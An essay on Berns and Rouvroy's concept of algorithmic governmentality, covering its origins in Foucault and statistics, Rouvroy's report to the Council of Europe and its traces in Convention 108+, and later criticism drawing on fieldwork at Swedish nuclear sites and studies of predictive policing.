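# Algorithmic governmentality in Europe: the uptake and criticism of Berns and Rouvroy's idea

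## What Berns and Rouvroy mean by algorithmic governmentality

Algorithmic governmentality, a concept from political and legal philosophy, means governing people through data. Under it, organisations automatically collect and analyse traces of behaviour on a very large scale, derive profiles from them, and use the profiles to anticipate and influence what people may do next. The Belgian scholars Thomas Berns and Antoinette Rouvroy developed the concept together from 2009 onwards. Berns teaches political philosophy at the Université libre de Bruxelles and specialises in the Renaissance and the philosophy of norms. Rouvroy is a legal philosopher at the University of Namur. *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (Rouvroy and Berns, 2013), an article in the French journal *Réseaux*, gives the fullest statement of the concept. Liz Carey-Libbrecht translated it into English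 as *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation*. Rouvroy later presented the argument to the Council of Europe in a 2016 report. Critics have accused the pair of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society by its own logic.

The French philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984) used the term "governmentality" for the ways people steer the conduct of others, as distinct from commanding them by law. In his lectures of 1977–78, he distinguished three forms of power. Law forbids certain acts. Discipline prescribes acts in detail, as a school timetable does. Under what he called security apparatuses, the authorities instead watch how things tend to happen, such as how a disease spreads or how goods move through a town, and adjust the surroundings until the result is tolerable.

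### From the census to the "statistical body"

The idea grew out of the history of statistics. Berns's 2009 book *Gouverner sans gouverner* ("Governing without governing") goes back to the first plans for a census at the end of the Renaissance. In Ouishare's interview *Govern by numbers to rule better*, Berns explains that the census served administrators and gave rulers new knowledge on which to base policy. It also had a moral purpose, since it reached into households, where the law could hardly follow. From this Berns draws a distinction that runs through all the later work. Lawmakers govern reality by telling people to act differently, while those who use statistics govern *from* reality. They register what people already do and take measures as though the facts left nothing to decide, which makes their rule look harmless. William Petty, one of the first demographers, promised in the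 seventeenth century that knowledge of the population would support an honest and inoffensive policy.

Rouvroy and Berns (2009), in *Le corps statistique*, applied this idea to computers. Their "statistical body" is what remains of people once an observer reduces them to correlations and ignores their intentions and even the causes of what they do. People's own accounts of their lives no longer have any authority over how others interpret them. This reduction relies on data mining, the automated search for correlations in large datasets, often without a prior hypothesis. A profile is a pattern of correlated traits that an organisation finds in many people's data and then applies to one person. Tax offices, for example, keep profiles of fraudsters. Anyone who shows enough of the listed traits receives the same prediction, whatever else is true of them. Rouvroy and Berns also noticed that a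 profile can help to bring about what it predicts. A person who sees only offers that match past tastes has fewer chances to acquire new ones, and each click then confirms the profile.

A year later Rouvroy and Berns (2010), in *Le nouveau pouvoir statistique*, made "algorithmic governmentality" their main term. They borrowed the word "dividual" from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze to describe a person whom institutions no longer treat as one individual but as a shifting set of fragments. They also judged data protection law unfit for the new situation and proposed three "meta-rights" to protect capacities that the law assumes people have, including the capacities to forget and to be undisciplined. In 2010 they called algorithmic governmentality incommensurable with the arts of governing that Foucault had described. By 2013 they had softened this view, writing that it corresponds fairly well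 to his security apparatuses, though with some new departures.

### The definition and its three stages

In the *Réseaux* article, Rouvroy and Berns define algorithmic governmentality as a type of "(a)normative or (a)political rationality" that rests on the automated collection, aggregation and analysis of massive data to model, anticipate and affect possible behaviour in advance. The bracketed "a" reflects the fact that the practice steers behaviour, as norms do, but looks as though nobody has laid down a norm or taken a political decision. They divide the practice into three stages, but add that in reality the stages merge and work better as a result.

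Algorithmic governmentality starts with the collection of unsorted data. Governments gather data for security and budgeting, companies for marketing, and scientists for research, while individuals post their own. Everyone stores as much as possible by default, often before deciding what the data are for. People leave these traces behind more than they hand them over, so they have little opportunity to consent and don't feel robbed. A single purchase or journey means almost nothing out of context, so people give up the record of it easily. This lack of meaning also makes the data seem objective, since nobody intended anything by them. Rouvroy calls the resulting outlook data behaviourism, the prediction of conduct from traces without regard to motives or reasons.

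In the next stage, data mining, machine-learning software generates hypotheses from the data, whereas older statistical methods test a hypothesis chosen beforehand. The resulting knowledge seems free of anyone's point of view. Rouvroy and Berns ask people to distinguish correlation from causation and to watch for self-fulfilling correlations, though they do not object to correlations as such. They also hold that politics consists partly in refusing to act on correlations alone. Their example is an insurer that could price every customer's risk exactly and in real time, which would eliminate the pooling of risks that defines insurance.

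The last stage is action on behaviour, as when a lender grants or refuses credit, an insurer sets a premium, or a shop suggests a product. Rouvroy and Berns observe that people can usually see the individual facts about themselves, but can rarely see the profile-level knowledge that others apply to them. They also expect this action to work more and more through people's surroundings. An organisation that can rearrange what a person encounters can make unwanted behaviour improbable, so it has less need to forbid it.

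### Four claims

On this description Rouvroy and Berns build four claims.

Rouvroy and Berns argue that profiles refer to no average and rest on no agreed convention. In the 1830s the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet treated the "average man" as a standard, and even an ideal, against which to measure everybody else. Data-mining software relates a person's data only to other measurements, and these relations keep changing. The point about convention comes from Alain Desrosières, a historian of statistics, who held that statistical information depends on agreements to treat different cases as equivalent. An unemployment rate depends on a decision about who counts as unemployed, so citizens can use the figure in an argument and can also dispute the figure itself. Rouvroy and Berns think that data mining removes the possibility of such a dispute, because there is no agreement for the public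 to reopen. Their own earlier work gives some reason to doubt that it disappears entirely. In 2009 they noted that what there is to predict depends on the application, and that choosing where to govern by prediction is itself a political matter.

The article's central claim concerns subjectivation, the process by which someone becomes a person who reflects, gives an account of themselves and can object. According to Rouvroy and Berns, those who govern by algorithm approach people through their profiles (potential fraudster, consumer, promising pupil) and no longer mainly through their understanding or their will. Earlier forms of power gave people ways to form a sense of themselves. Confession made believers examine their desires, and the law made people think of themselves as equals with a right to impartial treatment. People could even define themselves against the average man, because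 he was so plainly unlike any actual person. A person's "statistical double" gives them no such means of defining themselves. Rouvroy and Berns therefore see the main problem as the double's remoteness, rather than stolen privacy. It is too remote from people for them to have any relation to it, yet organisations need only the double to act.

Berns and Rouvroy also argue, for two reasons, that errors cannot put the system in crisis. First, a learning system takes in its misses as new data, so every failure refines the model. Second, in uses such as preventing crime or terrorism, operators follow the logic of screening and want to miss no true case, however many false alarms there are. Suppose that an airport screens a million travellers, ten of whom are dangerous, and that the software flags all ten along with one in every hundred harmless travellers. The guards will stop about 10,000 harmless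 people to find the ten, and by their own standard they will have succeeded. This second reason seems right where missing a case does far more harm than a false alarm, but it depends on what the operator wants. A bank loses money when it turns away good borrowers, so it has every reason to count those refusals as failures. The claim therefore probably applies to fewer cases than Berns and Rouvroy's general wording suggests.

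Their remaining claim concerns the law. Article 15 of the 1995 European data protection directive, which was in force when they wrote, protected people against decisions based solely on automated processing; Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) now does this. But the directive covered only personal data, meaning data about an identified or identifiable person, and Rouvroy and Berns point out that profiling can also work well on anonymous data. A shop does not need a visitor's name to adjust what the visitor sees. They qualify this point a few pages later, writing that anonymity now has only a relative meaning. If so, some of the data they call anonymous would be about identifiable people, and the law would cover it.

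### The captive traveller

The article contains one worked example. You look up a flight from Brussels to Pisa, leaving in three days, on an unnamed airline's website. The fare is 180 euros. You think this is too much, search elsewhere for half an hour, find nothing better and come back. The fare is now 230 euros. According to Rouvroy and Berns, the seller has meanwhile profiled you as a "captive traveller", because your browsing and departure date suggest that you really need the ticket and will pay 50 euros more. The increase also alarms you, since you fear the price will keep rising. If you switch to another computer with a different IP address (the number that identifies a connection to the internet), you will find the ticket at 180 euros again.

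Rouvroy and Berns are interested less in the 50 euros than in how the seller obtains them. The seller finds out how sensitive this buyer is to a change in price, then triggers a reflex so that the buyer makes the purchase before having time to think. Marketing departments present personalised offers as a service that follows each customer's wishes. Rouvroy and Berns would call this market segmentation, and they deny that it takes any account of the individual.

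The example is weak evidence. Rouvroy and Berns cite no measurement for it. They introduce the fare and the failed search with phrases such as "let's say", and then state the cause as fact. Others had the same suspicion at the time, and two French regulators, the data protection authority CNIL and the consumer protection directorate DGCCRF, jointly inspected online shops. They announced the outcome in a press release, the DGCCRF's *IP Tracking* (2014). Hogan Lovells' *IP Tracking*, a law firm's summary of the findings, reports that the regulators found no ticket prices that varied with the customer's IP address. They did find prices that changed with the number of seats left or the date of purchase, and booking fees that changed with the time of day. Some sites also took account of the page a visitor came from. People who came from a price comparison site saw a cheaper ticket and a higher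 booking fee, and paid the same in total.

The inspection covered French sites, so it does not show what a Belgian traveller would have seen. A fall in the number of seats left could explain a price rise within half an hour, but not why the old price would return on another computer. The finding about comparison sites does show that some sellers changed what they displayed based on a visitor's path across the web, which is part of what Rouvroy and Berns had in mind. They offer no evidence for the profile of the captive traveller itself, and the example is best read as an illustration of their fear.

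### What the authors do not claim

Rouvroy and Berns limit their thesis in several ways. When they call algorithmic governmentality independent of norms, they do not mean that the technology arises by itself. They write that machines depend on their initial design and carry their designers' expectations and world views, however autonomous the machines later become. Rouvroy and Berns also accept the work of sociologists who study how technologies and their users shape one another, and say they have simply chosen to look at something else.

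Berns and Rouvroy do not think that people are reducible to their data or wholly controlled by their devices. Their claim is about how power reaches people, who keep their capacity to understand and to want things. They also reject the idea of pure "desubjectivation", in which the individual dissolves into the network. They remark that many social media users work almost obsessively at producing a self, and that an intelligent environment that relieved people of trivial choices might free their minds for better things. Their fear is that occasions to become a subject are growing scarcer. This thesis is much more modest than the claim that the subject is disappearing, and it is harder to test because they do not say how to count such occasions.

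### Disparity and revolt

The second half of the article is about emancipation and relies on Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher who studied how individuals come into being. On Simondon's account, an individual takes shape, together with its surroundings, out of a tension between things that do not yet fit together. This lack of fit is called "disparity", and without it nothing new can form. Rouvroy and Berns think data mining is only superficially like this philosophy, though it too deals in relations and ignores fixed ranks and categories. Someone who governs by profiles tries to remove the very mismatches from which new meanings could come, using a system that anticipates surprising choices or absorbs them into the next version of the model. A person made up of many profiles is also still alone with them, because every profile refers back to that same person's presumed desires and risks.

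Berns and Rouvroy want to protect "the common", by which they mean the space in which people who differ have to address one another and explain themselves. They expect little from stronger individual ownership of data, which leaves people separated from one another. They admit that they have not resolved the questions they raise, and their article does not propose what an institution of the common would look like.

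In the short essay *Rendre la révolte impossible*, Berns (2013) argues that statistical norms, unlike laws, leave people no fixed rule to disobey. Legislators, in his account, make a law knowing that people may break it. They debate it, publish it in advance and attach a penalty, and the accused gets a trial in which the argument about the law continues. A statistical norm follows behaviour, and the system revises it when somebody deviates. Often nobody can even state the norm, because it changes constantly or because a company keeps it secret, as the big search engines do with their ranking methods. Berns's criticism extends beyond algorithms to technical standards, such as those of the ISO, and the duty to report on oneself, where he sees related tendencies.

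The captive traveller is an awkward case for this argument, because the traveller does escape, by changing computers. Berns could answer that this is evasion rather than revolt, since the traveller has left one profile without publicly contesting any rule. That reply seems fair, but it also means that the essay shows the loss of a certain public kind of disobedience, which is less than its title suggests. Berns also concedes that he has passed too easily over the commercial, security and political interests behind such norms. He explains that it seemed more urgent to show how far norms can spread when they look harmless.

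## How scholars and the Council of Europe took up the idea

Berns argued that a norm nobody can state is hard to disobey in public. Such a norm is just as hard to dispute before a judge or an official, which made the idea useful in legal scholarship. Due process is the legal term for fair procedure, in which people who face a serious decision should learn the case against them, have a chance to answer it and receive reasons. Rouvroy contrasted due process with data behaviourism in *The End(s) of Critique*, a chapter in *Privacy, Due Process and the Computational Turn*, which Mireille Hildebrandt and Katja de Vries edited. They conflict because a hearing examines what somebody did and why, whereas a forecast from data traces needs no account of motives.

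In *Of Data and Men*, Rouvroy (2016) draws on the chapter to argue that when nobody can criticise the criteria used to distinguish between people, the profiled person and the official who relies on the profile both have less responsibility. The person has fewer occasions to answer, and the official no longer has to give reasons and may eventually be unable to. One remedy is to audit the software for accuracy and bias, but this assumes that an objective decision is also a just one, which Rouvroy does not accept. She wants people to be able to challenge any decision that affects them, whether or not a computer was involved, and she wants the decision-maker to defend it as fair as well as accurate.

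### A report for Strasbourg

Rouvroy brought the argument to the Council of Europe in *Of Data and Men*. The Council is a human rights organisation, separate from the EU, and had 47 member states at the time. Its data protection treaty, Convention 108, dates from 1981, and by 2016 there was a draft revision. The bureau of the treaty's consultative committee had asked Rouvroy how data protection could cope with big data and what the revision might need. She went through the draft article by article and made proposals.

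The cover carries a disclaimer that the views are the author's and not necessarily the Council's. The commission is therefore good evidence that the Council wanted to hear the argument, but no evidence that it agreed.

### Categories and clusters

Much of the report concerns discrimination. Rouvroy thinks big data does even more harm there than it does to privacy. She distinguishes two ways of sorting people. In the first, categorisation, the group already exists, and someone looks for the features that place a person in it. People usually know that they belong to an ethnic group or a religion, so they can recognise themselves in the description and defend the group's interests together. EU directives protect a list of such characteristics, including sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, because experience has shown that people suffer for having them.

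Clustering software groups people whose data are alike, without predefined groups. The resulting clusters have no names, and their members do not know they are in them. Rouvroy mentions call centres that chose staff using software that looked for signs unrelated to the work, such as membership of two social networks rather than one or three. An applicant rejected for belonging to three networks would have no obvious legal claim, because membership of three networks is not a protected characteristic. The applicant would also probably never find out why they were rejected, or meet others rejected for the same reason.

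Some see this blindness to familiar categories as an advantage. Rouvroy reports the law scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that data mining would subject everyone to equal scrutiny. On this account, the majority dislikes data mining because its members would rather leave the burden of surveillance to small groups with no political power.

Rouvroy answers that the data already contain society's prejudices. If employers in a region have promoted few women, software that learns from their records will rate women as less likely to succeed and present past discrimination to a personnel manager as a neutral fact. This answer is convincing, but it narrows her point about clustering. European law also prohibits indirect discrimination, meaning the use of a neutral-looking criterion that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. That rule can apply to a cluster that largely coincides with women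 or with an ethnic minority, although the discrimination is difficult to prove. Only clusters that cut across all the protected groups fall entirely outside the rule. Rouvroy's wording is fairly careful, since she writes that anti-discrimination law "cannot easily be applied" to clustering.

### Why staff follow the recommendation

The draft treaty gave everyone a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing, unless somebody had taken their views into account. A lender might avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer suggests. Rouvroy therefore asks how free such an employee is. She uses the term "prescriptive force" for the degree to which a system's output binds people.

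Sometimes the force is physical, as when a car will not start until everyone has fastened their seatbelts. Rouvroy also imagines an airport system that responds to suspicious behaviour by stopping the lifts and closing the doors, instead of only alerting the guards. The airport would be closed even if the guards thought the alarm was mistaken.

Most systems only recommend, but Rouvroy expects staff to follow the recommendations because of how employers organise and assess the work. An employee who departs from a recommendation works more slowly, takes personal responsibility for the result and has to justify the decision if things go badly, while one who complies can blame the computer. The justification has to be as quantitative as the prediction, which leaves no room for clemency or for a sense that this case is unusual. Staff who never assess a case themselves may lose the ability to do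 so, leaving them helpless when the system breaks down.

Rouvroy cites no study of how often employees override such systems, and she hedges the claim with "conceivable" and "probably". Her argument, which is about incentives, should hold best where managers count the cases each person handles and notice only the mistakes that come from overriding the system. It seems weaker for someone like a doctor who has time to think and will also be held responsible for following bad advice. Still, it gives a good reason not to assume that having a human involved is a safeguard in itself.

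### Reasons in place of "reasoning"

Under the draft, people could also ask for "the reasoning underlying data processing" when an organisation applied the results to them. Rouvroy calls this right unrealistic and paradoxical. Self-learning software finds correlations by induction, and there may be no reasoning that anyone could put into words. The right would require people to see something that human perception cannot take in. She argues that even a successful explanation of the calculation would not be enough unless people also learned where the data came from, what instruments recorded them and how they were cleaned.

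She proposed rewording the article so that a person would instead receive the reasons for the decision "in view of his or her specific circumstances", and added that nobody should reduce those circumstances to the profile. The bank would then have to explain why it refused this applicant, rather than how the software arrived at its result. An employee who knew only that the applicant had a low score would have no reason to give, and would have to examine the case or disregard the score. In practice, this rule about information would also limit how far an organisation could rely on profiles.

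An obvious weakness of Rouvroy's proposal is that an employee could follow the score and come up with reasons afterwards. Rouvroy trusts that the prospect of a challenge will force decision-makers to take responsibility, and sometimes it will. But whoever hears the challenge would need to find out whether the stated reasons were the real ones. That requires some knowledge of what the system recommended and on what basis, so her proposal probably still depends on part of the transparency she had given up as unattainable.

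Rouvroy's other main proposal is that, where indirect discrimination is suspected or the method is plainly opaque, those who use the system should have to prove that it has no discriminatory effects. Victims can rarely show that software has discriminated against them, because its criteria may be opaque even to the employer who uses it, industrial secrecy protects those criteria, and usually nobody intended any harm.

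The sentence she drafted for the treaty is stricter than this. It would have required organisations to demonstrate to the supervisory authority that their automated decisions have no such effects, and it does not mention a prior suspicion. The sentence relied on Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits discrimination, but she saw that it was uncertain how far that article applies between private parties, such as a company and a job applicant. She made both changes to the treaty conditional on removing this uncertainty.

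### Who cited the report

Four Council of Europe texts followed within six years. The consultative committee issued the *Guidelines* on big data (2017), drafted by Alessandro Mantelero of the Politecnico di Torino. Germany and Ireland objected to them, and three other states abstained. The Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments sit, adopted the revised treaty, *Convention 108+*, on 18 May 2018. Benoît Frenay, a computer scientist, and Yves Poullet, a lawyer, then wrote *Profiling and Convention 108+* (2020), of which an earlier version dates from November 2019. The ministers adopted *Recommendation CM/Rec(2021)8* in November 2021, when the treaty had still not entered into force. The guidelines and the recommendation are advice to states and organisations, and the profiling report expresses only its authors' opinions.

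The guidelines cite neither Rouvroy nor Berns, but Rouvroy thanks Mantelero in her report for "extremely relevant comments" and cites an article of his on consent. He evidently knew at least part of her argument a year before the committee issued the guidelines, so it plausibly influenced them. But some of the ideas may equally have come to her from his comments on her draft.

Frenay and Poullet do name Rouvroy. Poullet, who wrote the legal part, credits "our colleague A. Rouvroy" with the term "algorithmic governmentality". The bibliography includes *Of Data and Men* and a chapter that Rouvroy and Poullet wrote together in 2009. This shows that Poullet took up the idea, though he already knew her work well. Berns's name does not appear.

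Poullet also narrows the concept. Rouvroy and Berns use it to describe a whole way of governing, but he discusses it under one heading in a list of risks, "the risk of manipulation". He illustrates it with nudges, or suggestions that steer people without ordering them, such as a route for a driver, an estimate of reoffending for a judge or a book for a reader. Since salesmen have always steered people, he considers it wrong only when somebody abuses another person's weakness, which he would judge by weighing the interests involved in each case. Regulators can apply that test, but it leaves out the claim that mattered most to Rouvroy and Berns, that people lose occasions to reflect and answer back even when nobody cheats them.

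### What became of the proposals

Rouvroy attacked the right to "reasoning", but the adopted treaty kept it in the same words, now as Article 9. Under the Council of Europe's guidelines, too, a human decision-maker should supply the reasoning on request, including its consequences for the person concerned.

Poullet agrees with her diagnosis. He calls the treaty's wording "vague and erroneous", because a system that works by correlation does not reason. But he keeps the demand for transparency. He wants organisations to disclose which data they used (including anonymous data), where it came from, and roughly how much weight each kind carried.

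Whether this is feasible depends on the model, and Frenay's part of the profiling report gives an example at each extreme. An estate agent can estimate prices with a formula that gives fixed weights to floor area, number of bedrooms, nearby shops, pollution and age. The software learns the weights from past sales, and anyone can then see what an extra bedroom adds to the estimate. Google's Inception-v3, a neural network, has 23,885,392 parameters, and listing them would explain nothing. Rouvroy's objection is strong for systems like the network but too sweeping for the formula, since an agent could explain it in a minute even though it also comes from data.

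In their 2021 recommendation, the ministers compromised by asking organisations to give people meaningful information about the reasoning behind the profiling "or the model used". The recommendation defines a model as a "mathematical abstraction" that provides a simplified description of the data. This is almost word for word Frenay and Poullet's definition, so the drafters very probably used their report. Rouvroy is therefore connected to the ministers through Poullet, but the only demonstrable borrowing from Poullet is a technical definition that is not hers.

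Poullet supported her demand for reasons in the specific case more than the governments did. He reads the treaty as giving people the right to a written explanation of the criteria behind a decision and how those criteria apply to them. In one of his examples, a recruitment system rejects everyone who took more than five years to finish a master's degree, including a candidate who took seven because of illness. An accurate description of the system would not help this candidate, who needs somebody to consider the illness.

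Poullet allows exceptions, however, for purposes such as fighting fraud and for models that even their developers cannot understand. For such models, the organisation would hand over whatever information it had. Rouvroy would hardly accept this second exception, since the opacity of such models was why she asked for reasons. Poullet does not credit her with the idea in this passage.

The treaty does not contain the sentence she proposed on discrimination. The treaty requires organisations to examine the likely impact of their processing beforehand and design it to minimise the risk to people's rights, but that duty was already in the draft she was commenting on. The Council of Europe's guidelines are much closer to her argument. Under them, where there are indications "from which it may be presumed" that big data analysis has led to discrimination, organisations should demonstrate that it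 has not.

This is not necessarily her influence. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 had already shifted the burden of proof in court, using nearly the same phrase as the guidelines, "facts from which it may be presumed". Mantelero could have drawn on the directive, and the guidelines follow its wording more closely than hers.

Part of the 2021 recommendation fits Rouvroy's account of clustering. Its principle against discrimination covers "individuals, groups or communities", without restricting these to the protected characteristics. Its definition of high-risk profiling includes profiling with a significant impact on "the group of persons identified by the said profiling". Such a group may not have existed before the software found it, which makes it a cluster in Rouvroy's sense. The drafters give no source for the phrase. Poullet and Mantelero had also argued at length for protecting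 groups, so nobody can trace it to her in particular.

The term "prescriptive force" is also absent from the guidelines, although the concern behind it is present. Under them, the human decision-maker should be free to disregard a recommendation "on the basis of reasonable arguments". This helps an employee whose manager forbids any departure from the recommendations. It does little about the pressure that Rouvroy described, because employees still have to justify disregarding a recommendation but not following one.

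Poullet goes further, noting that others may treat a refusal to follow the computer as an error or as proof of bias. He would therefore judge whether a decision is purely automated by asking whether the person responsible has the time and competence to depart from the computer's proposal, and whether that person ever does so. The second question is valuable because an inspector could check the answer by counting those departures. Poullet quotes the European Commission, rather than Rouvroy, on the worry that people give machine output too much weight.

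Some resemblances concern anonymous data. Rouvroy cites research at MIT on three months of credit card records from 1.1 million people, with the names removed. Four random pieces of information were enough to re-identify 90% of them. She considered treating all such data as personal whenever they might affect someone's opportunities, but saw practical obstacles, since nobody can tell in advance which data will end up in whose profile. She proposed instead that organisations assess the risk of re-identification and review it regularly, and the guidelines include both duties.

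A footnote in the guidelines defines personal data more broadly than she thought workable, including any information used to single people out and make decisions about them based on group profiles. Under that definition, a shop that adjusts its offers to an unnamed visitor might well be handling personal data.

Rouvroy regarded free and informed consent to big data processing as largely illusory, because companies make it a condition of using their services and set the defaults in their own favour. She wanted people to have to opt in, and not to be offered benefits for doing so. Under the Council of Europe's 2021 recommendation, organisations should not make consent to profiling a condition of a service, and online intermediaries should by default give access to information about their services without personalising it. These provisions overlap with her concerns, but the default did not originate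 with her report, because the ministers had already recommended access without profiling by default in 2010, six years earlier.

Rouvroy ends her report with two "meta-rights", an idea she and Berns first proposed in 2010. The first is the faculty to disobey, which includes not doing what a model predicts. The second is the responsibility to account for one's own actions despite one's profile. The guidelines contain no equivalent of either, perhaps because it is hard to say what an organisation would have to do to comply with a person's right to be unpredictable.

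## Objections that the idea is too general and too deterministic

A right to be unpredictable is hard to put into practice partly because the thesis behind it is so broad. Rouvroy and Berns describe a single way of governing, shared by airlines, insurers and police forces, and they often illustrate it with imagined cases. Other scholars have studied particular systems closely or asked whether this way of governing is new. Some of them never mention Rouvroy and Berns, but their findings still bear on the thesis.

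### Human norms at two nuclear sites

The most detailed evidence comes from Jérémy Grosman and Tyler Reigeluth, two researchers close to Rouvroy and Berns. Grosman worked at Rouvroy's university and Reigeluth at Berns's, and a Belgian research project called "Algorithmic governmentality" funded both their doctorates. In *Perspectives on algorithmic normativities* (2019), they cite neither Rouvroy nor Berns, but they argue against the growing belief that machine learning is escaping human control.

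Part of their material comes from fieldwork between 2012 and 2015 in the Privacy Preserving Protection Perimeter Project, which the European Commission funded. About a dozen companies, universities and public bodies wanted to build a system to detect threatening behaviour automatically. They chose two test cases in Sweden, the Oskarshamn nuclear power plant and a nuclear waste storage facility. The system was to combine ordinary and thermal cameras with microwave and acoustic sensors, and had to ignore snow, fog, squirrels and moose.

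The software needed examples to learn from. The engineers read regulations, visited the sites and interviewed security workers, then wrote scenarios in which a jogger runs near the plant, a boat approaches the storage facility at speed, or a truck drives straight at a fence. They met twice, for about a week each time, to act out the scenes themselves, running awkwardly through an empty field strewn with cables and sensors. Back in their laboratories, they went through the recordings frame by frame, circling each moving body and labelling what it was doing. The labelled recordings became the ground truth dataset, the examples engineers use to train and check a learning system.

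Training repeats the same steps for each batch of scenes. The software sorts the scenes into threatening and harmless, and a script compares the results with labels the engineers supplied. Any disagreement with a label counts as an error, and the script adjusts the software to reduce these errors.

This counts against the claim that profiling rests on no convention. Somebody had to decide which kinds of running, sailing and driving to group together as threats, and Desrosières had this sort of agreement in mind when he wrote about treating different cases as equivalent. Rouvroy and Berns could fairly answer that the public had no chance to discuss it, but that is a different complaint. Engineers settled this convention in a field and a laboratory, whereas people can argue about the definition of unemployment in public. If outsiders could see the scenarios and the labels, they could dispute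 those too.

The evidence on false alarms is more damaging. The guards of a nuclear plant required false alarms to stay below a certain threshold, because otherwise the system would disorganise their surveillance. Rouvroy and Berns expect operators to put up with endless false alarms to avoid missing a threat, and if any operators would do so, it should be these guards. If the sensors picked up 2,000 harmless movements a day and the software misjudged one in a hundred, the guards would face 20 false alarms a day and would probably soon stop hurrying to check them. The engineers translated the guards' requirement into metrics, which are formulas for scoring a system's behaviour, and tried to reduce false alarms as well as missed threats.

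But the guards were protecting their own work, not the jogger, much as a bank that worries about refusing good borrowers is protecting its profits. A threshold allows every false alarm below it, and the people the system wrongly flags have no say in where that threshold is set.

One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all profiling, but it cannot show how common such cases are. The Swedish project also used supervised learning, in which people provide the right answers beforehand. Rouvroy and Berns were thinking mainly of open-ended data mining, and clustering software works without such labels. A guard can say that a fox is not an intruder, but a shop that groups its customers by their purchases has no right answer to show that a customer is in the wrong group. People still decide which data to include, how to measure similarity and often how many groups to form. Grosman and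 Reigeluth mention comparable choices in surveillance, such as whether to consider speed, trajectory or colour, but the fieldwork at the nuclear sites provides little evidence of how much such choices matter when the data are unlabelled.

Grosman and Reigeluth's discussion of recommender systems comes closer to the case Rouvroy and Berns had in mind. Services such as Netflix and YouTube train their software largely on users' past behaviour and generally judge it by how much users engage with its recommendations. Each recommendation affects what people watch, and the software then learns from what they watched. Grosman and Reigeluth ask what it would mean for such a recommendation to be false. They add that the engineers themselves find it difficult to explain the results, even in retrospect. This resembles Rouvroy and Berns's picture of a system that treats its errors as more data to learn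 from. But the engineers still choose the measure of success and clean the data with the company's interests in view. They therefore set a norm here too, although it concerns what is good for the company and doesn't define a right answer for any particular viewer. The thesis fits recommender systems much better than alarm systems, but it is worded too generally to show this difference.

### The talk about self-learning machines

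Reigeluth (2018) criticises Rouvroy and Berns by name in *La prédiction algorithmique comme activité sociale*, published in the same journal as their 2013 article. He quotes their claim that profiling escapes averages and conventions because the devices teach themselves. He does not judge whether this is right, but objects that they reduce norms to discourse, because they infer the norms that machines follow from the way people talk about self-learning machines. A technical norm then looks like a programme, with a single meaning that somebody wrote down in advance.

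Reigeluth thinks that the behaviour of learning software is never fully predetermined. He takes from Simondon the idea that a machine has a "margin of indetermination", a range within which nobody has fixed its behaviour beforehand. He also doubts that automatic behaviour and invention are opposites, and gives the example of a door. People press the handle without thinking until the door sticks, then vary the force and order of their movements until something works. Rouvroy and Berns had used Simondon to argue that data mining removes the mismatches from which new things arise, whereas Reigeluth uses him to argue that a learning machine can produce something new as it operates.

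At the nuclear sites, people put their norms into the software, whereas Reigeluth argues that the software's output may surprise them. He presents his approach as distinct from an analysis of discourse, without claiming to refute it.

The claims made for PredPol clearly went beyond what its software did. This Californian start-up, founded in 2012, sold American police forces software that marked the places where crimes were supposedly about to happen. The sociologist Bilel Benbouzid investigated PredPol in 2016. His *Who Benefits from the Crime?* does not mention Rouvroy or Berns, but it reports that the company's marketing relied on a comparison with earthquakes, in which one crime, like one tremor, makes others nearby more likely for a while. During the launch, police forces could get a 60% discount if they agreed to promote the product.

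The company would not publish its algorithm, so Benbouzid turned to David Marsan, a French seismologist whose work had influenced it. Marsan tested his own algorithm on public records of burglaries in Chicago. In his best model, only 1.7% of future burglaries were triggered by earlier ones. He strongly doubted that such models could do better than a simple map of where burglaries had been frequent. The pattern of burglaries had also changed between 2014 and 2015. Marsan thought that burglars had probably changed their methods, and that they might also react to patrols guided by predictions, which would make them harder to predict.

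This is an indirect test of PredPol and covers one crime in one city. But the remark about burglars who respond to patrols is a difficulty for Rouvroy and Berns, who held that every failure refines the model. Failures improve its predictions only as long as the future resembles the past. If people change their behaviour because of the predictions, the newest data may describe a pattern that is already disappearing.

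The police can act on a bad forecast as easily as on a good one, so poor prediction does not refute the whole thesis. Benbouzid argues that police managers cared more about controlling patrols than about prediction. PredPol's software took in location data from the patrol cars. A square on the map stayed red until a car had passed through it, then turned blue, and became green once officers had spent enough time there, for example 5% of a working day. The software most plainly steered the conduct of the police officers. Benbouzid worries that a force that followed the map strictly could leave some residents with less protection, because the data came mostly from victims' complaints, and people who expect nothing from the police often do not complain.

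In *Algorithmic Reason* (2022), Claudia Aradau, a scholar of international politics, and Tobias Blanke, who works in the digital humanities, ask why companies went on selling predictive policing software after reports had concluded that the Chicago police's version did not work. They think that dividing algorithms into those that work and those that fail overlooks what people do with them. This part of their argument supports Rouvroy and Berns.

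Elsewhere Aradau and Blanke trace the phrase "algorithmic reason" to Rouvroy's *The End(s) of Critique*, but they cite her and Berns among the scholars who see a dramatic break with the past. They also describe algorithmic governmentality, as Rouvroy and Berns present it, as "highly depoliticizing". They think the change is distinctive but not a rupture, and they want to avoid stories of loss. They therefore build their book around what they call scenes, many of which are open disputes, such as the one that followed Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance or the parliamentary inquiry into the data firm Cambridge Analytica.

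Such scenes show that the use of algorithms can become political. They are weaker evidence about everyday profiling, because the best-known ones began only after leaks or whistle-blowing. A few famous scandals are compatible with Rouvroy and Berns's fear that people have fewer and fewer occasions to object.

Berns and Rouvroy anticipated the charge of determinism. Their 2013 remark that machines carry their designers' expectations is a good answer to anyone who accuses them of believing that technology develops by itself, but it does not adequately address the evidence from the nuclear sites. If machines carry their designers' expectations, the public has something to dispute, and the claim about conventions ignores this.

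At an October 2014 seminar organised by the philosopher Bernard Stiegler at the Centre Pompidou in Paris, Rouvroy distinguished what data miners do from what she called "Big Data ideology", in which data seem to come straight from nature. The transcript of her talk and her discussion with Stiegler appeared in English as *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016). In practice, she said, producing raw data takes sophisticated work, and data scientists clean away the context that gave the data meaning. She distinguished the practice from the ideology four years before Reigeluth's article.

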